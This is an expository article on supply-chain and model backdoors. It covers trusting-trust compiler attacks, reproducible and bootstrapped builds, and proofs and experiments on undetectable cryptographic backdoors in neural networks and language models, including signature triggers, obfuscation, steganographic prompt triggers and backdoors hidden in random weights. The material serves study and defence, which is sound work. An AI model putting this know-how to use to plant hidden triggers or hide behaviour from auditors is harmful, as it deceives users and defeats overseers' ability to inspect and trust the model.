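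When exact reproduction is impractical, an auditor can accept what Wheeler calls a semantically equivalent build, ignoring differences that should not affect how the program runs, such as dates or a stray configuration file. This is easier to achieve but, unlike a bit-for-bit comparison, requires the auditor to judge which differences are harmless.

Reproducible builds alone do not expose a trusting-trust attack, because everyone who repeats the build with the same infected compiler gets the same infected binary. Diverse double-compiling addresses this by also using a compiler with a different history.

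### Starting from 357 bytes

Another approach is to remove most of the binaries that might hide an attack. The Bootstrappable Builds project, which grew out of the reproducible builds effort in 2016, tries to shrink the bootstrap seed, the set of binaries a build starts from, until a person can read all of it. Unlike NixOS, GNU Guix can start from a single 357-byte program, about a thirtieth the size of Thompson's clean compiler. In hexadecimal, it would fill about ten lines of text.

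The seed program is far too small to compile C. Developers use it to build a slightly more capable tool from source, use that tool to build another, and continue until they have a simple C compiler. This compiler can build a more capable one, such as tcc, which can compile GCC 4.7 but no later version. GCC 4.7 can then compile newer versions. Malka and colleagues describe the Guix bootstrap as building the whole toolchain above the seed from source that people can audit.

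Finding and maintaining the path takes work, because someone has to establish which old version can build which newer one and keep the old versions working on current processors. Some software may have no complete path. Gradle, a build tool, depends on the Kotlin language, and building Kotlin requires both Kotlin and Gradle. Gradle also depends on the Scala language, whose first release needed a proprietary component.

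Even when the seed is readable, someone must read a great deal of source, and the build still depends on other software. On Guix, a Linux kernel and existing build software start the seed program, pass files to it and store the results. A tampered kernel could alter those files. The builder-hex0 project addresses this with a very small kernel made for building compilers, so the early steps do not depend on a prebuilt Linux binary.

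The hardware below the kernel is harder to check. In 2016 researchers at the University of Michigan demonstrated a sabotaged processor whose backdoor could be as small as one logic gate and reacted only to an unlikely sequence of operations. An auditor cannot compare two chips the way she compares two files, and chip designers often have no legal right to see the final layout of components they buy from others. Gabriel Somlo has built a computer that avoids some of this risk by using a reprogrammable chip, whose manufacturer knows less about how the buyer will use it. The computer can run Linux and rebuild its own software and hardware design, but in 2020 it ran at about 65 MHz, far slower than an ordinary processor.

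Developers are still working on smaller and more varied starting points. In January 2026 Laurent Huberdeau presented a reproducible C toolchain that starts from the POSIX shell, the standard command interpreter on Unix systems. Several groups have written such shells independently, so an auditor could in principle start from more than one and compare the results. Camlboot, a project for the OCaml language, already combines the two approaches by building the compiler up from simple implementations and then checking the result with diverse compilation.

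### A tampered tool on both sides

All of these comparisons can fail if both builds pass through the same infected tool, such as Malka and colleagues' altered `strip`. A clean second compiler doesn't help in that case, because the altered `strip` adds the same code to any compiler's output.

Repeating the build on another machine does not help either if that machine starts from the same seed. Both the build and the infection are deterministic, so the second machine reproduces the backdoor bit for bit.

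The experiment does not contradict Wheeler's proof. He assumed that everything used in the rebuild is free of attacks that would affect the result, and an infected `strip` breaks that assumption. He also warned that an attacker could use an assembler, a linker or the operating system, and proposed treating any such component as part of the compiler under test. The weakness arises because people usually replace the compiler and keep everything else, as Wheeler did in his own GCC trial.

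An auditor could use his proposal to catch the altered `strip`. She would build `strip` from source on a system whose compiler and `strip` are unrelated to the NixOS ones. Her copy might have different bytes from the NixOS copy, but it should do the same job. She would then rebuild the NixOS tools, including `strip` itself, with her copy in place of the suspect one. The rebuilt `strip` would lack the added code, and comparing it with the suspect copy would show the difference. She would have to do the same with the other possible carriers, `patchelf`, `install` and `cp`.

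Bootstrapping from a tiny seed would also break the chain, because there would be no prebuilt `strip` to infect the first one built from source. Malka and colleagues discuss this approach but did not test it against their attack. It would work only if the auditor built every tool from the seed instead of using a copy already on her system.

### One correct binary

These checks are possible because clean source and a deterministic build have only one correct output. Another compiler or other settings may produce a different binary that also has no backdoor, so the auditor must first specify the compiler's source, the version of every library and all the settings. A binary then fails the check if it differs from the correct one by even a single bit. The auditor needs a way to produce the correct binary without relying on anything the attacker controlled, but she does not need to know what a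 backdoor looks like or where it might be.

Engineers had to make builds repeatable by removing the dates, random numbers and uninitialized bytes that made the output vary from build to build. If two untampered runs can still produce different results, as two training runs with different random numbers do, a mismatch is no longer evidence of tampering.

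## Model backdoors triggered by a digital signature

Honest training has no single correct result, so Goldwasser and colleagues defined an undetectable backdoor by comparing the range of models an honest trainer might produce with the range a dishonest one might. Their first construction can put a backdoor into any classifier. It uses digital signatures, which software publishers use to prove that an update came from them.

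### The formal definition

The definition adds an honest training algorithm, Train, to the pair Backdoor and Activate. Train and Backdoor both learn from labelled examples from the same source. Train returns a classifier h, and Backdoor returns a classifier h̃ with its secret key. Activate then uses the key to turn an input x into an altered input x′ such that

$$\lVert x' - x \rVert \le \gamma \qquad \text{and} \qquad \tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x).$$

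Here the two answers are +1 and −1, and γ is the largest change Activate may make. Without this limit the definition would be trivial, because Activate could replace a rejected loan application with a completely different one that any good classifier would approve.

The backdoor is undetectable with respect to Train if, for every data source, no efficient distinguisher has more than a negligible advantage in telling the outputs of Backdoor from those of Train. The inputs must also be longer than n bits, where n is the security parameter, to leave room for the secret.

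Undetectability is relative to a particular honest training algorithm, Train. A strange component in a model is evidence of a backdoor only if honest training would not have put it there. If Train adds the same component to every model, an auditor who finds it learns nothing about whether the model has a backdoor.

Backdoor may otherwise do anything, even ignore the training program that the customer specified. But its classifiers must be as accurate as honestly trained ones, so triggered inputs must be extremely rare in ordinary data. Goldwasser and colleagues doubt that data poisoning (slipping altered examples into the training data) could meet the white-box version of the definition, because statistical defences already find traces of it.

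### Why seeing a trigger may not help

A backdoor is non-replicable if seeing triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. Suppose that Snoogle, the company that trained the bank's loan classifier, sells altered applications to customers. Without this property, a customer who bought several might work out how to alter other people's applications and start a competing business. An investigator who found some in the bank's records might also try to work out how to make them.

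Goldwasser and colleagues define non-replicability by comparing two situations. In the "real" one, an outsider has the model and can submit inputs of her choice to Activate and see the altered versions. In the "ideal" one, she has only the model. In both, she tries to produce two inputs that are close together but get different answers. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every efficient method in the real situation, some efficient method in the ideal situation succeeds as often, up to a negligible difference.

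The definition compares the two situations because most classifiers have ordinary adversarial examples, which she might find without any help, so a rule that she must never find a new pair could be impossible to satisfy. She also may not use an altered input from Activate as the altered half of her own pair. Otherwise she could take a triggered input, change it slightly so that it no longer triggered the backdoor, and submit the two as a new pair.

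Non-replicability is separate from undetectability. For example, the white-box backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues hide in randomly drawn weights are undetectable but easy to copy, because the same addition triggers them on every input.

### A checksum that almost no input passes

Goldwasser and colleagues first describe a simpler backdoor that uses no cryptography. The attacker divides the numbers in the input into n groups and picks a secret random bit for each group. He then adds to the network a circuit that counts the non-negative numbers in each group and checks whether the count's parity (odd or even) matches the group's secret bit. If every group matches, the network outputs the sign of one input number that the attacker chose in advance. Otherwise, it outputs the original network's answer.

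A given input passes with probability 2⁻ⁿ over the attacker's choice of secret bits. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest an n of around 2,048, which is large enough that no test set will contain an input that passes. But the attacker can make any input pass by changing the sign of at most one number in each group. He may need one more change to set the answer, so he alters at most n + 1 numbers.

The weakness is that the network contains the secret bits. Anyone who reads it can trigger the backdoor as easily as the attacker, and someone who collected enough triggered inputs could work out the bits without reading the network.

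### Replacing the checksum with a signature

In a digital signature scheme, the owner uses a secret signing key to compute a signature, a string of bits that depends on both the key and the message. Anyone with the matching public key can check whether the signature is valid for that message. The scheme is secure if no attacker without the signing key can efficiently produce a new valid pair of message and signature, even after seeing the owner's signatures on many messages that the attacker chose.

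The attacker puts only the public key in the model. He treats each input as having three parts: a main part w, a single bit y that encodes the answer he wants, and n bits σ where a signature can go. The backdoored model is then

$$\tilde h(w, y, \sigma) = \begin{cases} (-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature on } (w, y), \\ h(w, y, \sigma) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

To trigger the backdoor, the attacker sets y, signs w and y together with his secret key, and writes the signature into the last part of the input. This changes at most n + 1 bits. He doesn't need the training data or any retraining, since the original model h remains intact inside the new one.

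An auditor cannot efficiently find the backdoor by querying the model. The original and backdoored models give the same answer to every input that does not contain a valid signature, so a query can help her only if it contains one. Any efficient way of finding such a query would also be an efficient way of forging signatures. This holds whether she chooses her queries at random, takes them from real data or bases each one on the previous answers.

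Someone searching for a trigger without the signing key gets no hint that she is getting close, because a signature with one wrong bit produces the same output as a random string. When searching for ordinary adversarial examples, she can often watch the classifier's confidence fall as she alters the input, and keep the changes that lower it.

The proof assumes only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. Any one-way function can be used to build a secure signature scheme. This is a much weaker assumption than that a particular lattice problem is hard.

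Studying triggered inputs does not help an outsider find new inputs that fool the model. Suppose that she studies many of them and then produces a new input and an altered version that changes the model's output. If the altered version contains a valid signature, she has forged one. Otherwise, she has found an ordinary adversarial example, and Goldwasser and colleagues show that she could have found it without the attacker's help. She could have created her own pair of keys, put her public key into a copy of the model, and made as many triggered inputs as she wanted to study. An adversarial example found this way would also work on the real model, because the two copies differ only on inputs with valid signatures.

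This limits tests of robustness. Suppose that Train always produces classifiers with no adversarial examples. With the backdoor, every input has a close neighbour that gets the opposite answer, but nobody without the key can efficiently find one. A tester who can only query the backdoored model would get the same results as for the robust original, so she could not certify that the backdoored model was robust.

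### A signature in a small image

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 values, one each for the red, green and blue in every pixel. Each value is a number from 0 to 255, stored in eight bits. Changing the lowest bit changes the value by 1, which is too little for anyone to see.

Suppose, as an illustration, that the attacker uses a scheme with 512-bit signatures and reserves the lowest bit of 512 values for the signature:

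| Quantity | Amount |
|---|---|
| Bits in the image | 24,576 |
| Bits reserved for the signature | 512 |
| Bits that the attacker signs | 24,064 |
| Values that change, on average | about 256 of 3,072 |
| Largest change to any value | 1 step out of 255 |

About half of the reserved bits will already be right by chance, so the attacker changes only about 8% of the values, though he may have to change one more to set the answer he wants. The signature covers everything else in the image, so it stops being valid if someone brightens a single pixel or copies the 512 bits into a different picture.

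The auditor has almost no chance of finding a valid signature by trial and error. Ed25519, a widely used scheme with signatures of this length, is designed so that forging one takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. An auditor who made a billion queries a second for the age of the universe would make about 2⁸⁸. Even if each query counted as one of those steps, the chance of success would be around one in a trillion.

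*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* tested a version of this attack in 2025 on ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. It used images from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of 32 by 32 pixel images, and ImageNet, whose larger photographs were scaled to 224 by 224. A decoder reads the hidden bits from fixed places in the image and passes them to a program that checks the signature. If the signature is valid, the system swaps the scores of the most likely class and another class.

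| Accuracy with an Ed25519 signature | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model, ordinary images | 92.26% | 80.11% |
| Backdoored model, signature in the wrong place | 92.29% | 80.11% |
| Backdoored model, valid signature | 0.80% | 1.03% |

These figures confirm that the backdoor works and stays inactive without a valid signature in the right place. The evidence that nobody can find it by querying the model still comes from the proof. In the experiment, a single misplaced pixel stopped the trigger, although Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an attacker could use error-correcting codes to make a signature less fragile. Another signature scheme, Dilithium2, is meant to resist quantum computers, but its signatures take 2,420 bytes. That is over six times what the lowest bits of a CIFAR-10 image can hold, so the experimenters could use it only on ImageNet.

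Dilithium2 was also slow. Decoding the message and signature took up to 25.8 times as long as an ordinary classification by ResNet-18. The proof of black-box undetectability covers only the model's answers, not its response times, so a customer who timed the responses might notice the delay. A faster decoder or a larger classifier would reduce this problem, since decoding would take up a smaller share of the total time.

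The tested version also seems to lack a property the paper claims for it. The attacker signs only a short text and the image's correct label, then hides the text, label and signature in the image. Because the signature doesn't depend on the rest of the image, someone with one triggered image could copy the hidden bits into another and trigger the backdoor there. Goldwasser and colleagues' construction prevents this by signing the rest of the input.

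*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* also proposes uses that would benefit a model's owner, including a watermark that helps the owner prove a service is running a stolen copy. The owner assigns arbitrary labels to 100 images of handwritten digits and signs each image. The model returned all 100 assigned labels when the signatures were valid, but without valid signatures it returned only 14% of them in the CIFAR-10 version and none in the ImageNet version.

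In another test, the experimenters simulated 100 customers whose copies returned different sets of labels, so that the owner could trace a leaked copy. Each copy matched its own labels perfectly and matched another customer's at most 23% of the time for CIFAR-10 and 2% for ImageNet. These uses work only if other people can query the model but can't access its files. Someone who had the files could delete the signature checker, which is separate from the classifier.

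### What a reader of the network can see

Goldwasser and colleagues put the check inside the network. This is always possible because a neural network can compute anything a circuit of logical operations can. The checking circuit runs alongside the original network, and a final component selects one of the two outputs.

An auditor who can read the architecture and weights may well notice the signature-checking circuit, because ordinary training is unlikely to produce a large group of neurons that carries out exact logical operations and affects the answer only through a switch at the end. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the circuit in their general construction, and they acknowledge that a reader might discover it. They also describe a version based on lattice signatures, which a network only four layers deep can check. This network could fit beside a deeper classifier without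 adding layers and might look more natural, but they could not prove it was undetectable.

The weights contain the public key, which lets the auditor recognise a valid signature but not create one. Even with the complete description of the backdoored model, she cannot efficiently find an input on which it differs from the original.

An auditor may not need a valid signature to deal with the backdoor. Once she has found the circuit that checks signatures, she can remove it or use the public key to search the bank's records for applications that contained a valid signature. For the backdoor to survive an audit of the weights, the attacker has to hide this circuit as well as the signing key.

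### Hiding the check by obfuscation

Obfuscation means rewriting a program to be very hard to understand without changing what it does. Goldwasser and colleagues considered it but concluded that the best-studied form, indistinguishability obfuscation, did not offer a strong enough guarantee. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, found a way to use it by also changing what the honest trainer does.

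An indistinguishability obfuscator takes a circuit and returns another circuit that computes the same function. If two circuits have the same size and give the same output for every input, no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart. The guarantee does not apply if their outputs differ on even one input. A clean model and a backdoored model give different outputs on triggered inputs, so this guarantee alone does not prove that their obfuscated versions are indistinguishable.

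Kalavasis and colleagues get around this with a pseudorandom generator, for example one that stretches a 128-bit seed to 256 bits. The attacker adds a check that runs the generator on certain low-order bits of the input and compares the result with a 256-bit string stored in the circuit. The proof compares three circuits:

- The clean circuit has no check.
- The dummy circuit has a check, but its stored string is truly random.
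- The live circuit has a check, and its stored string is the generator's output for a secret seed that the attacker knows.

A truly random string of that length is almost never a possible output of the generator, so almost certainly no input can pass the dummy circuit's check. The dummy circuit then computes the same function as the clean one. Once the clean circuit is padded to the same size, the obfuscated versions of the two are indistinguishable.

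The dummy and live circuits differ only in the stored string. Anyone who could tell them apart could also tell the generator's output from a random string, which the generator's security rules out. Therefore, no efficient algorithm can tell the obfuscated clean circuit from the obfuscated live one, even though only the live one has a backdoor.

The attacker needs a puzzle that is hard when drawn at random, which a pseudorandom generator provides. A puzzle that is only hard in general would not be enough. Kalavasis and colleagues consider a check that passes only if the input solves a particular logical formula. Finding a solution may be hard in general, but for any fixed formula with a solution, a simple distinguisher can have that solution built in.

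A backdoor that relied on the generator alone would be easy to copy, because the same seed works for every input. Kalavasis and colleagues therefore also require a valid signature on the rest of the input. The attacker knows both the seed and the signing key. Someone who has seen triggered inputs might learn the seed but could not sign a new input without the key.

The trainer first converts the trained neural network into a circuit. This introduces a small rounding error because the network works with real numbers and the circuit with bits. He then obfuscates the circuit and converts the result back into a network. A dishonest trainer does the same but adds the signature check to the circuit before obfuscating it.

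Kalavasis and colleagues prove that the backdoor is white-box undetectable and non-replicable, assuming one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The trainer can first train the network by any method, as long as the network's output does not change too sharply with its input. For any ε above zero, he can choose settings that let him bring the output within ε of the value he wants by changing each input value by at most ε.

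### The cost, and what the honest models look like

Cryptographers have had candidate obfuscators based on well-studied assumptions since 2021, so the obfuscation this theorem requires is plausible. But Kalavasis and colleagues state only that the number of steps is polynomial in the number of gates, M, which allows a huge range. For a circuit with a billion gates, M² steps would be 10¹⁸ and M¹⁰ steps would be 10⁹⁰. They describe their constructions as purely theoretical and leave open whether less rigorous methods of obfuscation could give a practical version.

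A more basic objection is that the proof shows only that a backdoored obfuscated network looks like an honest obfuscated network, not that either looks like the output of ordinary training. An auditor who expected ordinary weights could therefore reject both. Goldwasser and colleagues had raised the same objection to earlier work by Moitra, Mossel and Sandon, who used obfuscation to disguise a model that was useless outside its training data.

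Kalavasis and colleagues reply that honest companies have good reasons to obfuscate. Unobfuscated weights can reveal a company's methods and parts of its training data, some of which may be private. They compare this to Microsoft distributing Office as a binary without source code. If obfuscation became normal, a customer could not treat it as a sign of dishonesty.

This reply makes the scenario plausible, but much of the objection still stands. As Kalavasis and colleagues explain, obfuscation is meant to ensure that someone who has the weights can learn little more from them than from queries. An auditor of an obfuscated model therefore has white-box access mostly in name, so it is less surprising that she cannot find a backdoor. The result seems stronger as an argument against accepting obfuscated models than as evidence about models with plain weights. A bank cannot rely on an audit of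 an obfuscated model, but the theorem does not apply if the bank can insist on plain weights.

### Signatures and secret checks in language models

Text has no low-order bits that an attacker can change without anyone noticing. For language models, Kalavasis and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker has a steganographic function, which can hide a secret message in an ordinary-looking prompt and later recover it. The backdoored model contains an honest language model and a malicious one, and uses the honest one unless the hidden message is the right seed. Under the same assumptions as before, and provided that honest language models are obfuscated too, this backdoor is white-box undetectable.

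They do not build the steganographic function, but suggest that one might work by spelling a word normally to represent 0 and with a common typing error to represent 1. A 128-bit seed would then need at least 128 suitable words, about half of them misspelled, so the prompt would hardly look ordinary. A subtler method might avoid this. They also leave out the signature, because it is not clear how to divide a prompt into a part to sign and a part that can hold the signature, or even how to define non-replicability for text. Someone who recovered the seed from one triggered prompt could therefore use it in others.

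All of these constructions assume that the attacker controls the finished model. An attacker who can only add training data has a harder task, because the model has to learn the check from the added examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) proves that such an attacker cannot install a check that is as hard for others to reconstruct as a cryptographic one.

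Suppose the attacker labels some inputs as triggers and others as ordinary, and training on these examples produces a model that reliably tells them apart. The training procedure has then learned the check from the examples, so a defender who knows the procedure and has as many labelled examples from the same source can use it to train a model that recognises triggers equally well. If the check is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn, the attacker's training will not learn it either, and the backdoor will not work.

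Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using two checks of the same form, each with a secret key. In the easy version, the key was a single secret position, and the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the check rose together. In the hard version, recovering the key meant solving a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard, and neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance. In a further test with checks of varying complexity, the defender needed about as many examples as the attacker if the defender's labels were exact. The defender needed more examples when using an existing method to produce the labels, and the extra number grew with the complexity of the check.

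The proof assumes that the defender has examples correctly labelled as triggers. She might get them after an attack, but an auditor who suspects a backdoor and has never seen a trigger has none. The result concerns only the reconstruction of the check and does not establish that she could detect a backdoor. It also does not rule out other ways of putting a secret into a model. *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns et al., 2024) describes a cryptographic check written directly into the weights of a transformer, the usual architecture for language models. The check is meant to stop others from finding the trigger, but the method does not fully hide the circuit. An attacker can also tamper with the random numbers used in training, which for some kinds of network lets him hide a backdoor from someone who reads every weight, without any obfuscation.

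## Backdoors hidden in randomly drawn weights

An auditor can check that a set of random weights has the right average and spread, but no single weight has a correct value to check against. Goldwasser and colleagues used this to design two backdoors meant to be undetectable even to an auditor who has every weight. In both, the attacker runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and changes only how he draws the random weights in the first layer.

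### Why random numbers give cover

The attack works on networks whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed while the trainer fits only the output layer. An honest trainer draws each first-layer weight from the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The attacker needs a different distribution that no efficient test can distinguish from this one, but that comes with a secret for controlling the layer.

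If no efficient method can distinguish the attacker's weight distribution from the honest one, the backdoor in the finished model is undetectable too. Suppose an auditor had an efficient test for backdoored models. Someone with a batch of weight vectors of unknown origin could put them in a first layer, train the output layer honestly and run the auditor's test on the result. This would be an efficient way to tell which distribution the vectors came from, which contradicts the assumption.

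This argument holds for any data and any efficient way of fitting the output layer, including methods designed to make a classifier robust to small changes in its input. It also holds if the attacker reveals his random numbers, since the auditor can already see them in the first layer. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the attacker could even give a customer a valid cryptographic proof that he ran a particular program on particular data, because he did run that program. The customer would also need a guarantee about where the random numbers came from.

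### Changing the sign of every cosine

The first of the two constructions uses random Fourier features, a method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007 as a cheap substitute for classifiers that compare each input with many known examples. The network has one hidden layer. Each unit in it has a random weight vector g and a random shift b between 0 and 1, and computes

$$\phi(x) = \cos\bigl(2\pi(\langle g, x\rangle + b)\bigr),$$

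where ⟨g, x⟩ means multiplying the matching entries of g and x and adding up the results. The output layer takes a weighted sum of these cosines, and the sign of the sum is the classifier's answer. Training sets only the weights in this sum.

The cosine here returns to the same value whenever ⟨g, x⟩ grows by 1, and it changes sign whenever ⟨g, x⟩ grows by ½. The attacker therefore wants a secret vector s for which ⟨g, s⟩ is a whole number plus a half in every unit. If he adds s to an input, then

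$$\langle g, x + s\rangle = \langle g, x\rangle + k + \tfrac12 \quad\text{for some whole number } k, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \phi(x+s) = -\phi(x).$$

Every cosine changes sign, so the weighted sum does too, whatever the output layer's learned weights are. The backdoored network does exactly the same calculation as a network without the backdoor, so there is no added checking circuit for an auditor to find, as there is with the signature backdoor.

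With honest weights, ⟨g, s⟩ could be any number. The attacker has to draw vectors g for which ⟨g, s⟩ is always close to a half-integer, and researchers have nicknamed the resulting distribution "Gaussian pancakes". Plotted as points in space, honest weight vectors form a round cloud that is densest in the middle. The attacker's vectors form a similar cloud made of thin parallel layers at right angles to s. The layers are obvious edge-on, but from almost any other angle they overlap and the cloud looks like an honest one. In two dimensions an auditor could turn the cloud until the layers appeared, but in hundreds of dimensions there are far too many directions to try.

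### Continuous learning with errors

The difficulty of finding the layers comes from a problem called continuous learning with errors, which Joan Bruna, Oded Regev, Min Jae Song and Yi Tang defined in 2021. The solver receives many pairs (y, z), where y is a random normal vector and z is a number between 0 and 1. The solver has to decide whether every z is random or there is a hidden vector s such that each z is the fractional part of ⟨y, s⟩ plus a small random error. The pancake distribution is the distribution of the vectors y in the second case whose z is close to ½.

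Bruna and colleagues proved that an efficient solver for this problem would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for finding approximately shortest vectors in any lattice. Because the result covers every lattice, a detector that worked only on randomly generated pancakes could be used to solve the problem on even the hardest lattices, so it is enough to assume that some lattices are hard. Later work replaced the quantum step with a non-quantum one. Other researchers provided evidence that does not involve lattices, proving that for closely related distributions, algorithms limited to estimating averages over the data, which include many standard statistical methods, need more than polynomial effort.

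The attacker can confine the secret to a few of the input's numbers, which makes the trigger less conspicuous but weakens the protection against detection for an input of a given size. In one setting used in the proof, the trigger changes only 100 of an input's 10,000 numbers and moves the input by a distance of 20. The vectors are then layered only within those 100 coordinates, so the auditor's problem is only as hard as a 100-dimensional one.

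The proof also assumes that the output layer never produces a score too close to zero. The values of ⟨g, s⟩ are only approximately half-integers, so each cosine changes sign with a small error, and the sum of these errors could outweigh a very small score.

### The Fourier backdoor in ordinary Python

In September 2026 Collins and colleagues built this backdoor with numpy and scipy, two free Python libraries for numerical work, showing that an attacker would not need specialised cryptographic software.

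Their main test used inputs of 64 numbers, a secret that occupied 10 of them, and 1,200 cosine units. The backdoored classifier was right on 68.8% of ordinary inputs, compared with 68.4% for a clean one. Adding the real key changed its answer on 86.9% of inputs, compared with 48.9% for a random false key.

According to the proof, the real key should work nearly every time. Collins and colleagues traced their key's lower success rate to how far they had let ⟨g, s⟩ fall from a half-integer. Their program had used a tolerance of 1/10, the loosest that met one of the proof's conditions. Over 1,200 units, errors of that size could add up to about 3.5, enough to outweigh many scores. When they tightened the tolerance to 1/1,000, the real key worked on 99.8% of inputs, and the false key still worked on about half.

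A tighter tolerance makes suitable vectors harder to find by trial and error. Even at a tolerance of 1/10, a method that generated random vectors and kept the suitable ones discarded about four in five. With larger secrets and the tighter tolerance, it would have needed tens of millions of attempts for a single model. The team therefore derived a formula for drawing suitable vectors directly.

They then looked for differences between clean and backdoored models with six statistical tests:

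| What they compared | Result |
|---|---|
| All first-layer weights with a normal distribution | p = 0.39 |
| The same, with a second test of normality | p = 0.18 |
| Directions in which the weight vectors spread unusually far | None found |
| Distribution of the classifier's scores | p = 0.08 |
| Proportion of inputs in each class | p = 0.74 |
| Distribution of scores after adjusting for scale | p = 0.31 |

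A p-value below 0.05 would have counted as a detection. Further experiments with different sizes of input, secret and hidden layer also detected nothing.

These results are better evidence of how easily an attacker can build the backdoor than of how well it hides. The team also compared two clean models and found no significant difference, which suggests that the tests do not raise false alarms but does not show that they can detect pancakes. For example, a test that pools all the weights is unlikely to detect layers that are visible from only one direction. The real evidence that the backdoor is hidden is the proof, which applies only when the secret is large enough. Collins and colleagues chose their sizes for convenience and do not claim that those sizes are secure. Their smallest secret occupied 5 of 64 numbers, which leaves only 7.6 million possible placements.

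They also point out that the inputs could expose the attacker. He adds the same vector every time, so a bank that kept its customers' applications might notice the same difference recurring between otherwise unrelated ones.

### A wider spread in one direction

Goldwasser and colleagues' other construction uses rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Each unit computes max(0, ⟨g, x⟩). The network answers "yes" if the average of these results exceeds a threshold, which the trainer chooses from the data.

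An honest trainer draws the weight vectors from N(0, I), the normal distribution with the same variance in every direction. The attacker picks a secret vector v of length 1 with only a few non-zero entries, and draws them from

$$N(0,\; I + \theta\, v v^{\mathsf T}).$$

The extra term raises the variance along v from 1 to 1 + θ and leaves it unchanged in every direction perpendicular to v.

To trigger the backdoor, the attacker adds λv to the input, where λ sets the size of the change. Each unit then receives ⟨g, x⟩ + λ⟨g, v⟩. The second term is positive in some units and negative in others, but a ReLU sets negative totals to zero, so a wider spread of totals raises the average output. If the totals have standard deviation σ, their average after the ReLU is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ.

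Suppose x has length 1 and is at right angles to v, with θ = 1 and λ = 2. Before the change, σ is 1 and the average is about 0.40. Afterwards, the variance is 1 + 2² × 2 = 9, so σ is 3 and the average is 1.20. This can turn a "no" into a "yes", but not the reverse.

An auditor trying to detect the altered distribution has to solve a version of sparse principal component analysis. Ordinary principal component analysis finds the direction in which a set of points spreads furthest. If there are about as many weight vectors as coordinates, the vectors will spread further in some directions than others by chance, which can hide a modest real difference. Because v has few non-zero entries, an auditor with unlimited time could examine every small set of coordinates separately, but there are about 10¹³⁵ ways to choose 50 coordinates out of 10,000.

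### Why the ReLU guarantee is weaker

Goldwasser and colleagues rely on an earlier result that connects sparse principal component analysis with the planted clique problem. The planted clique problem starts with a random network of n people in which each pair are friends with probability ½. The solver sees the whole network and must decide whether someone secretly chose k of the people and made them all friends with one another. No known polynomial-time method does this reliably when k is much smaller than √n.

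Many people have tried to find a fast method, but the assumption has less support than the lattice assumption because it concerns only random networks and has no connection to the hardest cases of another problem. Even the slow search is faster than cryptographers would like. In a random network with no planted group, the largest set of mutual friends has only about 2 log₂ n members, so searching for a slightly larger set is enough to detect a planted group. The search time grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential.

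A more serious problem is that the auditor's advantage is not negligible. She can sum the squares of all the weights. With d units and d coordinates, honest weights give a total of about d², with a standard deviation of about 1.4d. A backdoor with θ = 1 adds about d, or 0.7 of a standard deviation. If she compares the total with the midpoint between the two expected values, she will be right about 64% of the time, an advantage of roughly 0.28. A smaller θ would reduce her advantage, but the attacker would then have to change the input more.

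The appendix to the 2022 paper describes the two distributions as computationally indistinguishable for constant θ. Because this simple test exists, that can be true only in the looser sense common in statistics, where a test succeeds only if it is almost always right. Goldwasser and colleagues offered the construction mainly to show that their approach was not limited to cosines. They sketched the proof and did not try to optimise it.

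### A secret vector that the first layer cancels

The backdoor that Bogdanov and colleagues published in July 2026 also hides in a random first layer, but it makes two different inputs produce almost the same output, rather than making a small change to the input flip the answer.

The first layer multiplies the input, a list of n whole numbers, by a matrix A that has n columns but only m rows. The attacker has a secret vector z, whose n entries are all +1 or −1, for which Az is almost zero. For any input x,

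$$A(x+z) = Ax + Az \approx Ax.$$

The later layers receive nearly the same numbers for x + z as for x, so they give nearly the same output.

Finding such a z for an existing matrix is hard, so the attacker picks z at random first and then makes a matrix to fit it. For each row, he draws an ordinary random vector g and a tiny random target b, and uses

$$a = g - \frac{\langle g, z\rangle - b}{n}\, z.$$

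This gives ⟨a, z⟩ = b and changes the weights only slightly. If n is 1,000, ⟨g, z⟩ is typically about 32 in size, so each weight moves by about 0.03, while the weights are typically around 1.

Vectors like z also exist for honestly drawn matrices. There are 2ⁿ vectors with entries of ±1, and the chance that a particular one makes all m entries of Az about 2^(n/m) times smaller than usual is roughly (2^(−n/m))^m = 2⁻ⁿ. An honestly drawn matrix should therefore have at least about one such vector, and many more if the entries of Az are allowed to be slightly larger. The attacker's advantage is that he knows such a vector for his matrix.

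His matrices still don't follow exactly the honest distribution. Because he chooses z first, a matrix that suits more vectors is more likely to be chosen, and its probability is the honest probability multiplied by a number proportional to how many vectors it suits. Bogdanov and colleagues proved that this count varies very little among honest matrices when m is large but much smaller than n. The two distributions are then nearly the same, and nothing the trainer does with the matrix afterwards can increase the difference between them.

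### The theorem and its three constraints

The result applies to networks of any depth that meet three constraints:

1. The first layer is an m-by-n matrix of independent normal random numbers, with m smaller than n, and training leaves it unchanged.
2. The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. The distance between two outputs must stay between fixed multiples of the distance between the numbers that the first layer passed on. Mathematicians call such a function bi-Lipschitz.
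3. The inputs consist of whole numbers from a limited range, such as the 0 to 255 of an image.

Training methods that keep a random first layer already meet the first constraint. The second prevents an outsider from finding two inputs that the first layer separates but a later layer brings together, a case the proof would not cover. Without the third, the problem would be easy, because a matrix with more columns than rows always sends some non-zero vectors exactly to zero, and ordinary algebra is enough to find them. The entries of those vectors are generally fractions, whereas the lattice assumption applies when the entries have to be small whole numbers.

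Bogdanov and colleagues measure how much the secret helps the owner with a ratio they call the strength of the backdoor. The numerator is the smallest distance between two outputs that any efficient outsider can achieve with inputs of her choice. The denominator is the largest distance that the owner ever gets between the outputs for x and x + z. A strength above 1 means that the owner always gets two outputs closer together than any efficient outsider can.

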